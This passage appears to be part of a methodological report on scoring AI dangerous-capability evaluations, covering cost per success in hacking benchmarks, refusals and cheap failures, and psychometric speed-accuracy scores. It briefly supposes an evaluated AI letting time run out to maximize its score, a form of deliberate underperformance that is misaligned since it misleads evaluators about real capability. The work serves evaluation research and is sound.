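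In the invented attack, cost per success is 2,000 actions for Agent A and 50 for Agent C. It is undefined for Agent B, which never completes all five stages. The ranking is therefore C, A, B, and the ratio also shows that A needs 40 times as many actions per success as C.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose every run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier runs. The first success then comes on run k with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p, and the average value of k is 1/p. Multiplying this number of runs by the cost of each gives

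cost per success = c ÷ p = mean cost per run ÷ success rate

Successful and failed runs often cost different amounts. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* separates the two in a calculation of energy use, and the same formula works for money:

cost per success = cost of a successful run + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failed run

The fraction (1 − p) ÷ p is the average number of failures before the first success. At a success rate of 5%, there are 19 failures for each success, so the length of a failed attempt matters far more than the length of a successful one.

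*AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI chips, points out that the formula needs the mean cost, not the median. If nine runs cost $1 each, the tenth costs $91 and one of the ten succeeds, the cost per success is $100, but dividing the median cost by the success rate would give $10. AISI's figure of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is a median, so it may differ from the model's cost per success even though all 12 runs succeeded.

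An attacker's actual cost also depends on luck. When the success rate is low, an attacker who spends the expected amount has about a 63% chance of succeeding. The chance is 50% at about 0.7 times the expected amount and 95% at about 3 times.

### Low success rates and affordable attacks

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report expected cost per success beside the success rate. The security company gives two examples from its own hacking challenges, both attempted by a model that it describes as state of the art:

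| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these two as practically solved. Many criminals could afford $224 or even $965, yet the model would count as unable to solve either challenge under a 10% success threshold, the example in Irregular's own method for deriving capability levels. We usually conclude that a person who fails 59 times out of 60 lacks the skill, but a model may have the skill and show it inconsistently, in which case the main obstacle is the price of running it again.

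This argument fails for an attacker who gets only one attempt. A system that always succeeds for $100 and one that succeeds in 1% of runs for $1 each have the same cost per success, but only the first is useful to that attacker. The equivalent ratio in psychology, response time divided by accuracy, has the same problem.

The table also shows how much the run limit can affect the result. In the second challenge, there are about 23 failed runs for each success. A failed run costs roughly $41.60 and a successful one $7.15. Failed runs are expensive because they continue until the limit, which was 1,000 steps in this challenge and 100 in the other. An attacker could give up sooner. If every successful run cost less than $10, stopping each run at $10 would lower the cost per success from $965 to about $240. Evaluators can look for the cheapest limit by dividing the average cost of a run by the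 success rate at each point on the success curve.

Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, and the margin of error could be very wide. One success in 24 runs would give a success rate of 4.16%. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Publishing $965 without such an interval gives a false impression of precision.

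### Costs in developers' system cards

Some developers now publish these costs. OpenAI included Irregular's figures in its system card for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) did the same for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2: success rate | GPT-5.2: cost per success | GPT-5.2-Codex: success rate | GPT-5.2-Codex: cost per success |
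|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 83% | $10.80 | 80% | $5.90 |
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | $3.70 | 79% | $32.80 |
| Evading detection | 73% | $12.90 | 49% | $17.90 |

GPT-5.2-Codex attempted only medium and hard challenges, so the table can't show which model was more efficient. The costs are also averaged over solved challenges only, which leaves out the money spent on challenges the model never solved. Failing an expensive challenge can therefore lower a model's average. If a model solves one challenge for $5 and another for $50, its average is $27.50. If its successor solves only the first, again for $5, the average falls to $5.

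Reporting is uneven even within one company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, but the Irregular results in its system card include only success rates, not costs. According to Irregular, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the success rate on the CyberGym benchmark, the mean cost of a trial and the average cost of a successful trial. Readers can calculate cost per success by dividing the mean cost of a trial by the success rate.

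Irregular's reports on newer models compare costs without giving dollar amounts. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The cost of successful runs is weaker evidence about an attacker's expenses, because the successful run can be a tiny part of the total, as in the $965 challenge, where it was less than 1%. But Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, so its cost per success was probably lower too, unless its failed runs were much more expensive.

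### When no run succeeds

If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. *AIChipBench* describes the ratio in this case as "undefined, not zero". A spreadsheet that fills the blank with a zero would make the least capable system look like the cheapest attacker.

Evaluators can still calculate a lower bound. If the true success rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

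p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n failures, evaluators can say with about 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/n. The cost per success is then above c ÷ (3/n) = nc/3, which is one third of the evaluators' total spending.

For this reason, a report that a model never solved a challenge should include the amount spent. Irregular contrasts a challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that evaluators abandoned after $2. The bound is about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second. Evaluators can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that an attack costs more than $1,000 per success, they need to spend about $3,000 without a success.

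Small tests can easily miss an affordable attack. If evaluators had run Irregular's second challenge only ten times, for a total of about $400, and the true success rate was 4.16%, they would have had a 65% chance of seeing no success. In that case, they could have concluded only that the attack costs more than about $130 per success, far below the expected cost of $965.

The lower bound applies only to runs of the length that evaluators allowed. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, a thousand failed runs of 10 million tokens each would have produced a very high lower bound, even though some models can complete the attack with a larger budget.

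### Refusals and other cheap failures

Cost per success becomes misleading when evaluators pool many tasks, because a system can lower the ratio by failing cheaply. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from professional competitions. Each model attempted every challenge three times, which makes 117 runs:

| Model | Success rate | Refused runs | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge |
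|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 | $1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 | $3.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | $1.64 | Undefined |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solved challenge because it refused 91% of its runs almost at once. The software stopped a run at the first refusal it detected, so these failures cost very little. The 11 runs that Sol didn't refuse all succeeded. Sol solved only a tenth as many challenges as GPT-5.5, but it would rank as the most efficient attacker if the models were compared by cost alone.

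(The last column divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Cost per successful run is therefore about a third as high, at $0.14 for Sol and $0.39 for GPT-5.5, but the ranking is the same.)

Two further results suggest that neither Sol's low success rate nor its low cost reflected its ability. After OpenAI verified the evaluators' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the challenges, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date of the test and the service behind the model may also have affected this result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which used different challenges and tested Sol without the public version's safeguards, found that its average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. On Cybench, Sol's cost per success had been little more than a third of GPT-5.5's.

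OpenAI corrects for refusals in some biology tests by counting them as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model could do. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the expert reference of 80%. The correction is useful for a success rate but would make cost per success meaningless. On Cybench, it would turn Sol's refusals into 106 successes at about a cent each. A better approach is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI does this in biology when it tests for its highest risk level and the public model would refuse.

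Even with refusals turned off, a system can fail cheaply by giving up. Suppose two systems each attempt an easy task and a hard one once. System X solves the easy task for $1 and gives up on the hard one after spending 10 cents. System Y solves the easy task for $1 and the hard one for $9.

| Task | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | $1 | $1 |
| Hard | Undefined | $9 |
| Both tasks pooled | $1.10 | $5 |

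The pooled ratio makes X look more than four times as efficient, but the two systems are equally efficient on the easy task, and only Y can do the hard one. Evaluators should therefore publish the cost per success for each task alongside the success rate, and give a lower bound on the cost where every run failed. On Cybench, this table would have no cost per success for at least 28 of the 39 challenges Sol attempted, because Sol succeeded only 11 times.

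### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Pooling can mislead even when a system puts equal effort into every task. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that the simple formula can't predict the cost of retrying across a set of tasks unless all of them are equally hard for the system. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success, half have a 10% chance, and each attempt costs $1. One attempt at every task completes half of them, for $2 per success. A second attempt at each remaining task raises the completed share only to 59%, because most of those tasks are hard. Average spending is then $1.50 per task, or $2.54 per success. If every task had a 50% chance, two rounds of attempts would complete 75% for the same $1.50 per task, and the cost would stay at $2 per success.

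An attacker should expect to pay $1.11 for an easy task and $10 for a hard one, so the pooled $2 doesn't describe either kind.

Huang measured the effect with existing records of an agent that repairs software. The agent, built on GPT-5, had attempted each of 500 programming tasks four times. By replaying these attempts in different orders and stopping at the first success, Huang estimated what a policy of retrying would cost:

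| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per success | Cost of each success added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

If the agent had had the same 59.7% chance of success on every task, four attempts would have completed 97% of them. It completed only 70%, and each additional success from the fourth attempt cost more than fourteen times as much as a success on the first. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per success by about 77% in a larger set of coding agents, but by 24% in tests of customer-service agents.

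The pattern in these non-dangerous tasks also appears when a hacking agent gets a larger budget for each run. In the Cybench comparison, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per run, at a cost of $1.03 per solved challenge. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45 each. The roughly four extra challenges cost about $4.60 each, so if the harm depends on solving one of them, the average greatly understates the cost of the attack.

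### Attempts that affect one another

Total cost divided by the number of successes always correctly describes the runs that evaluators made. As *AIChipBench* notes, using it to forecast the cost of further attempts requires an assumption about how those attempts are related. The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before.

This assumption can fail when success depends on a hidden property of the target. Suppose half of all company networks contain a certain flaw, a system exploits it in 20% of its runs where it exists, and each run costs $10. Across many networks, the success rate is 10% and the cost per success is $100. This is the right figure for an attacker who moves to a new network after each failure. An attacker who keeps trying the same network will pay $50 on average if the flaw is there and will never succeed if it isn't.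 After ten failures, the chance that the network has the flaw has dropped from 50% to about 10%, so the eleventh attempt has about a 2% chance of success, compared with 10% for the first.

Later attempts can also become more likely to succeed. Evaluators usually reset the system before every run, but a real attacker can keep notes from failed attempts and tell the model what not to try again, in which case the measured ratio overstates the attacker's cost. The ratio understates the cost if a failed attempt alerts the defenders and they block the way in. Evaluators could measure the first effect by letting the system carry its notes from one run to the next, and part of the second by adding defenders who respond to alarms.

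### Prices and an attacker's other expenses

A cost in dollars goes out of date as token prices fall. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. Many more people could then afford the attack, even if no model had become more skilled. Irregular recommends repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts next to the dollar costs, so that anyone can apply current prices to old results without rerunning the tests.

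Token counts also help distinguish a more efficient model from a cheaper one. When Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it assumed the same price per token for both, so the savings it found came from differences in token use. This is the right comparison for tracking capability. To estimate what an attack would cost today, evaluators need the price an attacker would pay, which may be zero if they use a stolen account.

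Evaluators also pay for different things than attackers do. Kassianik and colleagues count only model tokens in their Cybench costs, not the computers that ran the agents. A skilled group with good tools of its own may spend less per attempt than the evaluators, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluators' software may spend more. Irregular suggests adding a safety margin for such differences. A margin makes sense for attackers with better tools, but it should lower the estimated cost, because the test is meant to avoid underestimating the danger.

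Human labour can cost far more than tokens. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effort that a ten-person criminal group spends attacking small and medium-sized businesses. It assumes that half of the attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days per attack, or 17 person-days per success if all the ten-day attacks succeed. At an assumed wage of $200 a day, that is $3,400, more than three times the token cost of Irregular's $965 challenge. The estimate excludes the four members who build tools and maintain infrastructure. A model that works without supervision could replace much of this labour. But if someone has to prepare every run and check its result, a 4% success rate means doing so for about 24 runs per success, which takes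 three working days at an hour per run.

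## Single scores for speed and accuracy in psychology

Psychologists have combined speed and accuracy into single scores since the 1970s, and one of those scores is the reciprocal of the average time spent per correct answer. In a typical experiment, a person answers hundreds of simple questions, such as which of two groups contains more dots. The researcher records how long each answer takes and whether it is right.

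The difficulty is the speed-accuracy trade-off. The same test taker tends to make more errors when working faster, because a quick answer rests on less information than a slow one. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the pattern in insects, rodents and primates. Because everyone has to balance speed against accuracy, Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, warn that neither can be read directly as ability.

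A harder task usually makes people both slower and less accurate. A change in caution makes them slower and more accurate, or faster and less accurate. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, give a common formula for a question with two possible answers, where t is the mean response time:

accuracy = 50% if t is below δ

accuracy = 50% + (λ ÷ 2) × (1 − exp(−γ × (t − δ))) otherwise

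People who answer in less than the time δ can only guess. The other two constants set how steeply accuracy then rises (γ) and how high it can go (λ). With example values of δ = 0.2 seconds, γ = 5 and λ = 95%, the same person gets 80% right at 400 milliseconds (ms) per answer and 91% right at 600 ms. The person's ability is the same in both cases, but a researcher would prefer the first performance if they saw only the times and the second if they saw only the accuracy.

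### Dividing time by accuracy

The oldest combined score is the inverse efficiency score, which James Townsend and Gregory Ashby introduced in 1978:

inverse efficiency = mean time of correct answers ÷ share of correct answers

A lower score is better. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (Vandierendonck, 2018) gives the example of a person who takes 600 ms and makes errors 10% of the time, for a score of 600 ÷ 0.9, or 667 ms.

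The score ignores a shift in caution only if time and accuracy change by the same factor. Someone who speeds up to 400 ms and drops to 60% correct still scores 667. The curve above doesn't follow that rule, so the score changes with the person's pace:

| Mean response time | Accuracy | Inverse efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 50% | 400 ms |
| 300 ms | 69% | 437 ms |
| 400 ms | 80% | 500 ms |
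| 600 ms | 91% | 659 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 97% | 1,035 ms |

Pure guessing gets the best score in the table. Townsend and Ashby themselves warned in 1983 against using inverse efficiency where speed and accuracy might trade off, but researchers still do. *Cross-sectional differences in inhibitory control between adolescent badminton trainees and age-matched non-athletes* (2026) found that trainees had better inverse efficiency than non-athletes, and concluded that this formally ruled out a trade-off. It doesn't, because a group that gained speed by making more errors could also have the better score. Comparing the two groups' error rates is a more direct check.

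In practice, inverse efficiency can mostly reflect response time. Dietrich, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, asked 61 adults to judge 400 times which of two sets of dots was larger, a standard test of number sense. People who took longer were more accurate (a correlation of 0.51), which indicates a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Inverse efficiency had a correlation of 0.93 with response time but only 0.22 with accuracy, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation with accuracy was also in the wrong direction, since more accurate people tended to get slightly worse scores.

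The ranges of the two measures probably explain this. The slowest person's mean time was ten times the fastest person's, while the highest accuracy was only 1.7 times the lowest. In a ratio, the quantity that varies by the larger factor mostly determines the ranking. If costs in a hacking test differed a hundredfold between models and success rates only twofold, the ratio would rank the models almost entirely by cost.

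### The reciprocal of cost per success

Woltz and Was proposed the rate correct score in 2006:

rate correct score = share of correct answers ÷ mean time of all answers

The rate correct score is the number of correct answers per second of work. Cost per success is the mean cost of all runs divided by the success rate, so when cost is measured in seconds, it is the reciprocal of the rate correct score.

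Inverse efficiency differs from the rate correct score because it leaves out the time spent on wrong answers. Suppose a person's correct answers take 600 ms and the 10% that are wrong take 900 ms, so the mean is 630 ms. The rate correct score is 0.9 ÷ 0.63, or 1.43 correct answers per second, which is 700 ms per correct answer. Inverse efficiency is 600 ÷ 0.9, or 667 ms. The gap is small because errors are rare and not much slower than correct answers. In Irregular's hacking challenge with a 4.16% success rate, a successful run cost $7.15, so the inverse efficiency formula would give about $172, while the actual cost per success was $965.

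Vandierendonck compared the scores on data from 13 experiments in which people switched between two simple tasks. The rate correct score was worse than the other scores at detecting effects that were present in response times or errors, and it more often indicated strong effects that neither measure supported. He advised against using it, and advised using inverse efficiency only when errors are rare. These are good reasons to avoid the rate correct score when looking for small differences between experimental conditions. They matter less when measuring how much work a success takes, because the score measures that by definition.

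### Adding instead of dividing

The two newer scores add time and errors after putting them on a common scale. Vandierendonck's linear integrated speed-accuracy score (LISAS) converts errors into milliseconds:

LISAS = mean time of correct answers + error rate × (standard deviation of times ÷ standard deviation of errors)

Both standard deviations describe how much one person's answers vary. If the times have a standard deviation of 150 ms and 10% of answers are wrong, the standard deviation of errors is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The person who takes 600 ms then scores 600 + 0.1 × (150 / 0.3), or 650 ms.

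Liesefeld and Janczyk's balanced integration score (BIS) is a difference between two standardized values:

BIS = z(accuracy) − z(time)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a result lies above the average of the whole sample. A person who is one standard deviation more accurate than average and one standard deviation slower scores 0. The standard deviations are calculated from each person's average in each condition, not from single answers.

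Subtracting one standardized value from the other is essential. Dietrich and colleagues also tried a standardized score, but they averaged the two values. Their score rose with both accuracy (0.87) and response time (0.84), so people gained from being slow. This makes it closer to a measure of caution, although they suggested that it might control for the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Which scores ignore a change in caution?

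The inventors of LISAS and BIS disagree about whether any of these scores can control for the trade-off. Both sides tested the scores on simulated people, mostly with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which stand for the right and the wrong answer. Evidence accumulates faster when the person is more able or the question is easier, which makes answers quicker and more accurate. The boundaries are further apart when the person is more cautious, which makes answers slower and more accurate. A score that controls for the trade-off should change with the rate of accumulation but not with the distance between the boundaries.

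*On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021) reports four sets of simulations. The first simulated 100 people with 200 answers in each condition, and a speed-accuracy trade-off in which changes in time and errors offset each other exactly. The trade-off affected inverse efficiency and the rate correct score, but not LISAS or BIS. This was nearly guaranteed, because LISAS and BIS are sums and the simulated trade-off was linear. The second set used the drift-diffusion model with 40 simulated people, and the trade-off affected every score. Vandierendonck concluded that researchers should not use any of these scores to neutralise speed-accuracy trade-offs.

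Liesefeld and Janczyk reached the opposite conclusion about BIS. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 20 people who gave 1,000 answers in each of two conditions. The table gives the share of experiments in which a standard statistical test found a difference between the conditions:

| Measure | Only difficulty differs | Only caution differs |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 79.7% | 85.0% |
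| Accuracy | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| LISAS | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| BIS | 96.4% | 6.7% |

A score unaffected by caution would show about 5% in the last column, which is the test's false-alarm rate. In five more simulations with other settings, the figure was 6.7% to 11% for BIS and at least 83% for LISAS.

The choice of standard deviation explains the gap. In the simulation, extra caution made people 23 ms slower and about two percentage points more accurate. Avoiding those errors took only about 7 ms off their LISAS score, so they still looked worse. With the standard deviations from BIS, it took off about 24 ms, which cancelled the delay. LISAS divides by how much errors vary from one answer to the next. That variation is large because each answer is either right or wrong, so each error counts for little.

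This detail is easy to get wrong. Liesefeld and Janczyk found that Vandierendonck's program had used the variation between single answers for BIS as well, and had used the times of wrong answers instead of right ones. Vandierendonck (2021), in *Correction*, had already acknowledged the wrong standard deviation and reported that the correct BIS values tended to differ in all four studies. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Correction to*, reported that a copy-editing error had put the wrong standard deviation into their own printed formula for LISAS.

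When Liesefeld and Janczyk recalculated BIS on Vandierendonck's second data set, the corrected scores were still affected by the speed-accuracy trade-off, though less than the other combined scores. They attribute this to the simulated data, in which more caution lengthened response times but hardly reduced errors. In the smallest shift, responses took 7 ms longer and the error rate fell by only 0.14 percentage points, too little for any combined score to offset the delay.

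The design of their simulation, however, favored BIS. In the test of caution, every simulated person accumulated evidence at the same rate, and people differed only in caution and in the time they needed to see the question and press a key. The standard deviations therefore came largely from the trade-off that BIS was supposed to cancel. In a group whose members also differ in ability, as AI models do, the exchange rate between time and accuracy could be quite different. Liesefeld and Janczyk call their answer tentative and say that more comprehensive simulations would be desirable.

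Vandierendonck instead proposes mixing easy and hard questions at random, so that people cannot adopt a different pace for each kind. In his simulations, every score then detected the difference in difficulty, whatever the level of caution. Liesefeld and Janczyk reply that a person may recognise a hard question at a glance and give up on it early. Mixing also does not help when comparing two age groups or two AI models, because each test taker works at its own pace on every question.

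### Scores that depend on who else took the test

BIS is also poorly suited to fixed thresholds because it measures each result against the sample's average. The mean score in every sample is therefore zero, so a group of experts and a group of beginners would both average zero if researchers tested them separately.

Even the order of two test takers can depend on a third. In this invented example, system P succeeds in 80% of runs and takes 40 hours on average, and system Q succeeds in 60% and takes 20 hours. Evaluators test them once alongside a weak system (10%, 30 hours) and once alongside a slow one (70%, 120 hours):

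| Third system in the sample | BIS of P | BIS of Q | BIS of the third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.21 | 1.56 | −1.36 |
| Slow | 1.69 | −0.30 | −1.39 |

Including the weak system in the sample widens the spread of success rates, so each percentage point adds less to the score and Q ranks first because it is faster. Including the slow system instead widens the spread of times, so differences in speed matter less and P ranks first because it succeeds more often. With a danger threshold of 1, evaluators would flag Q in the first sample and P in the second, even though P and Q perform the same in both.

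Liesefeld and Janczyk consider the scale a matter of convenience, because experimenters usually care about differences within one study. Psychologists use the score for such comparisons. For instance, *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs* (2026) standardized BIS on its own 96 observations. Liesefeld and Janczyk suggest rescaling the score into milliseconds for those who prefer that unit, but the rescaled score still depends on the sample, because the conversion uses the same averages and standard deviations.

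Evaluators could instead fix the averages and standard deviations using one reference group, which would keep scores stable from year to year. But BIS would then be an ordinary weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much the reference group happened to vary, and a fast failure could still outrank a slow success.

### The signed residual time rule

Maris and van der Maas proposed a rule in 2012 that makes fast failures costly. Each question has a deadline. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2020), in *Accounting for individual differences in speed*, give the rule as

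score = (2X − 1) × (d − T)

where X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the deadline and T is the response time. The time left before the deadline is added for a correct answer and subtracted for a wrong one. With a deadline of 20 seconds, a correct answer after 5 seconds earns 15 points and a wrong one loses 15. After 18 seconds, the test taker can gain or lose only 2.

Guessing between two answers scores 0 on average under this rule. With a deadline of 2 seconds, the person from the earlier table therefore has an expected score of 0 when guessing at 200 ms, the pace that had the best inverse efficiency. The expected score rises to 0.96 at 400 ms and 1.15 at 600 ms, then falls to 0.93 at 1,000 ms. It peaks at a little over 600 ms, where the person gets about 91% right.

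On a single task, no failure can outrank a success, because a correct answer never scores below zero and a wrong one never scores above it. If evaluators treat the invented five-stage attack as one task with a deadline of 2,500 actions, Agent C gets 2,450 points, Agent A gets 500 and Agent B, which never finishes, gets 0 at most, which is the right order for judging danger. If they score each stage separately with a deadline of 500 actions, Agent A still gets 500, but Agent B gets 800 for its two quick stages and loses nothing if it works on the third until the deadline, so it again ranks above Agent A.

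### One trait for both time and accuracy

Maris and van der Maas derived a statistical model from the rule by requiring that a person's total score contain all the information about ability in the answers and times. In the notation of Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models*, with a standing for ability minus the difficulty of the question, the probability density of an answer X at time T is

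f(X, T) = a × exp((2X − 1)(d − T)a) ÷ (exp(da) − exp(−da))

When ability exceeds difficulty, correct answers tend to come early and errors late. When difficulty exceeds ability, the pattern reverses. Adding up the density over all response times gives the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−da))

This is a logistic curve, the standard shape in test theory. A longer deadline makes the curve steeper, which separates able people from less able ones more sharply. If a is 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is 73% with a deadline of 10 seconds and 88% with a deadline of 20 seconds.

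The model has only one trait for each person, so it assumes that two people of equal ability have the same expected response time on any given question and are equally careful. This is plausible only if everyone knows the scoring rule and tries to get the highest score. Someone who believes that only accuracy counts may check an answer until the eighteenth second and earn 2 points when they knew enough to earn 15, and the model would then underestimate their ability.

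### When people know the rule and still differ

Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, illustrates the rule with a row of coins that shrinks as time passes. The child wins or loses the coins that remain. Tijmstra and Bolsinova examined the answers of 3,099 users to 31 single-digit multiplication questions, each with a 20-second deadline.

If ability alone explained the times, a child's times on different questions should be only loosely related. Tijmstra and Bolsinova measured this with the first eigenvalue of the correlations between questions, which is larger when the times rise and fall together. The one-trait model predicted a value between 2.4 and 2.8, but the observed value was 10.3. Some children were consistently quick and others consistently slow, much more so than their ability could explain, even though they could see the coins. Tijmstra and Bolsinova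 suggest that differences in willingness to take risks may be a cause.

They fixed the model by adding a second trait for speed. To keep the mathematics manageable, they counted an answer as fast if it came in the first half of the time allowed, then scored each answer 0 if it was fast and wrong, 1 if slow and wrong, 2 if slow and right, and 3 if fast and right. The new model fit the children's answers much better. Ability and speed correlated at only 0.16, so a child's general pace was a weak predictor of skill.

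In simulations with 1,000 people and 40 questions, adding the speed trait reduced the mean squared error of the ability estimates by 27% to 33% when people differed in speed, and did no harm when they didn't. The one-trait model also overstated its precision, because it treated all of a person's habitual speed as evidence about ability. On the Math Garden data, its estimated reliability was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the two-trait model.

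Response times can still add information when a model uses them well. In *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth*, Park, Cornillie and colleagues (2019) simulated a practice system that tracked several skills at once. The system performed better using both speed and accuracy than using accuracy alone.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova see a case for leaving scores uncorrected in high-stakes examinations, because everyone knows the scoring rule and a person who is too cautious has chosen a poor strategy. Their correction is meant for tests that aim to measure ability accurately. A dangerous capability evaluation has high stakes, but it belongs with these tests because evaluators need to know what the system can do and have no obligation to reward it for choosing a good strategy.

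### Test takers who don't know the rule

The case for a one-trait score is even weaker for an AI system that evaluators have not told about the scoring, because it has no reason to save actions or tokens. A slow success may reflect limited ability or a habit of checking everything twice that one line of instructions would change. The system's pace also depends partly on settings that people choose. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on a reasoning-effort setting that a person chooses before the run. An attacker could choose a different setting from the one evaluators used.

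Telling the system the scoring rule would remove some of this ambiguity, but it could also change the behavior that evaluators want to observe. Under the signed residual time rule, an attempt with less than a 50% chance of success has a negative expected score, so a system maximizing its score would let the time run out instead. If it had a 30% chance of breaking into a network, it would never try, and evaluators would record no successes, even though an attacker using it would get in about three times out of ten.

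## Models that estimate ability and speed separately

Combining speed and accuracy into one score requires deciding how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth. Psychometricians can avoid this choice by estimating two traits for each test taker: ability, which governs the chance of a correct answer, and speed, which governs how long the answers take.

The ability half comes from item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to score large school and licensing tests. IRT places people and questions on the same scale. In a common version,

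chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d × (ability − difficulty)))

where d is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a discrimination of 1, someone one point above it succeeds 73% of the time. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table that shows who answered which question correctly. As Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, two test takers with the same number of correct answers can receive different abilities if they miss questions that discriminate differently.

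### Van der Linden's hierarchical model

In 2007, the psychometrician Wim van der Linden added response times in a hierarchical model. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) describes this model as the most popular way to analyse answers and times together. *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova and Molenaar, 2018) sets out its three main parts.

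The success model is an ordinary IRT formula that includes the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty, but not speed.

The time model is separate:

log of time = time demand of the question − speed of the test taker + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution, so the times follow a lognormal one, with most close together and a long tail of slow answers. Because the formula uses logarithms, a difference in speed multiplies every time by the same factor. A test taker whose speed is 1.39 lower than another's takes four times as long on every question, since 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4.

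The third part treats each test taker's ability and speed as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution, with the correlation between them estimated from the data. A positive correlation means that more able test takers tend to be faster. A similar distribution connects the difficulty of the questions to the time they take.

Difficulty and time demand need separate parameters because an easy question can take a long time. Lee, Hao and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, timed 445 people in a virtual volcano laboratory. Two of the 11 questions were very easy, but most people answered one within 10 seconds and took about 30 to 62 seconds on the other because they had to run a simulation. A lognormal curve described the total times well, apart from eight unusually slow people. In hacking tasks, scanning a large network likewise takes little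 skill but a lot of time.

The model assumes that, once ability and speed are known, whether someone took unusually long on a question doesn't help predict whether that answer is right. It also assumes that, of these two traits, only ability affects success and only speed affects time. Answers to different questions must be related only through the two traits, which must stay constant throughout the test.

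The model can assume that success doesn't depend on speed, even though people make more errors when they hurry, because it measures "effective" ability, which is ability at the pace the person chose. De Boeck and Jeon report van der Linden's own caution that a person who took the same test with more care would show a higher ability and a lower speed. The model compares people, but it can't show how one person's accuracy would change at another pace.

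### Two agents on one task

Suppose two agents attempt a task with a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1. One has an ability of 2 and takes four times the reference time. The other has an ability of −0.5 and takes exactly the reference time. If we ignore the noise in the times, the results are:

| Agent | Ability | Time (reference = 1) | Chance of success | Success × squared time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
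| Slow | 2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Quick | −0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

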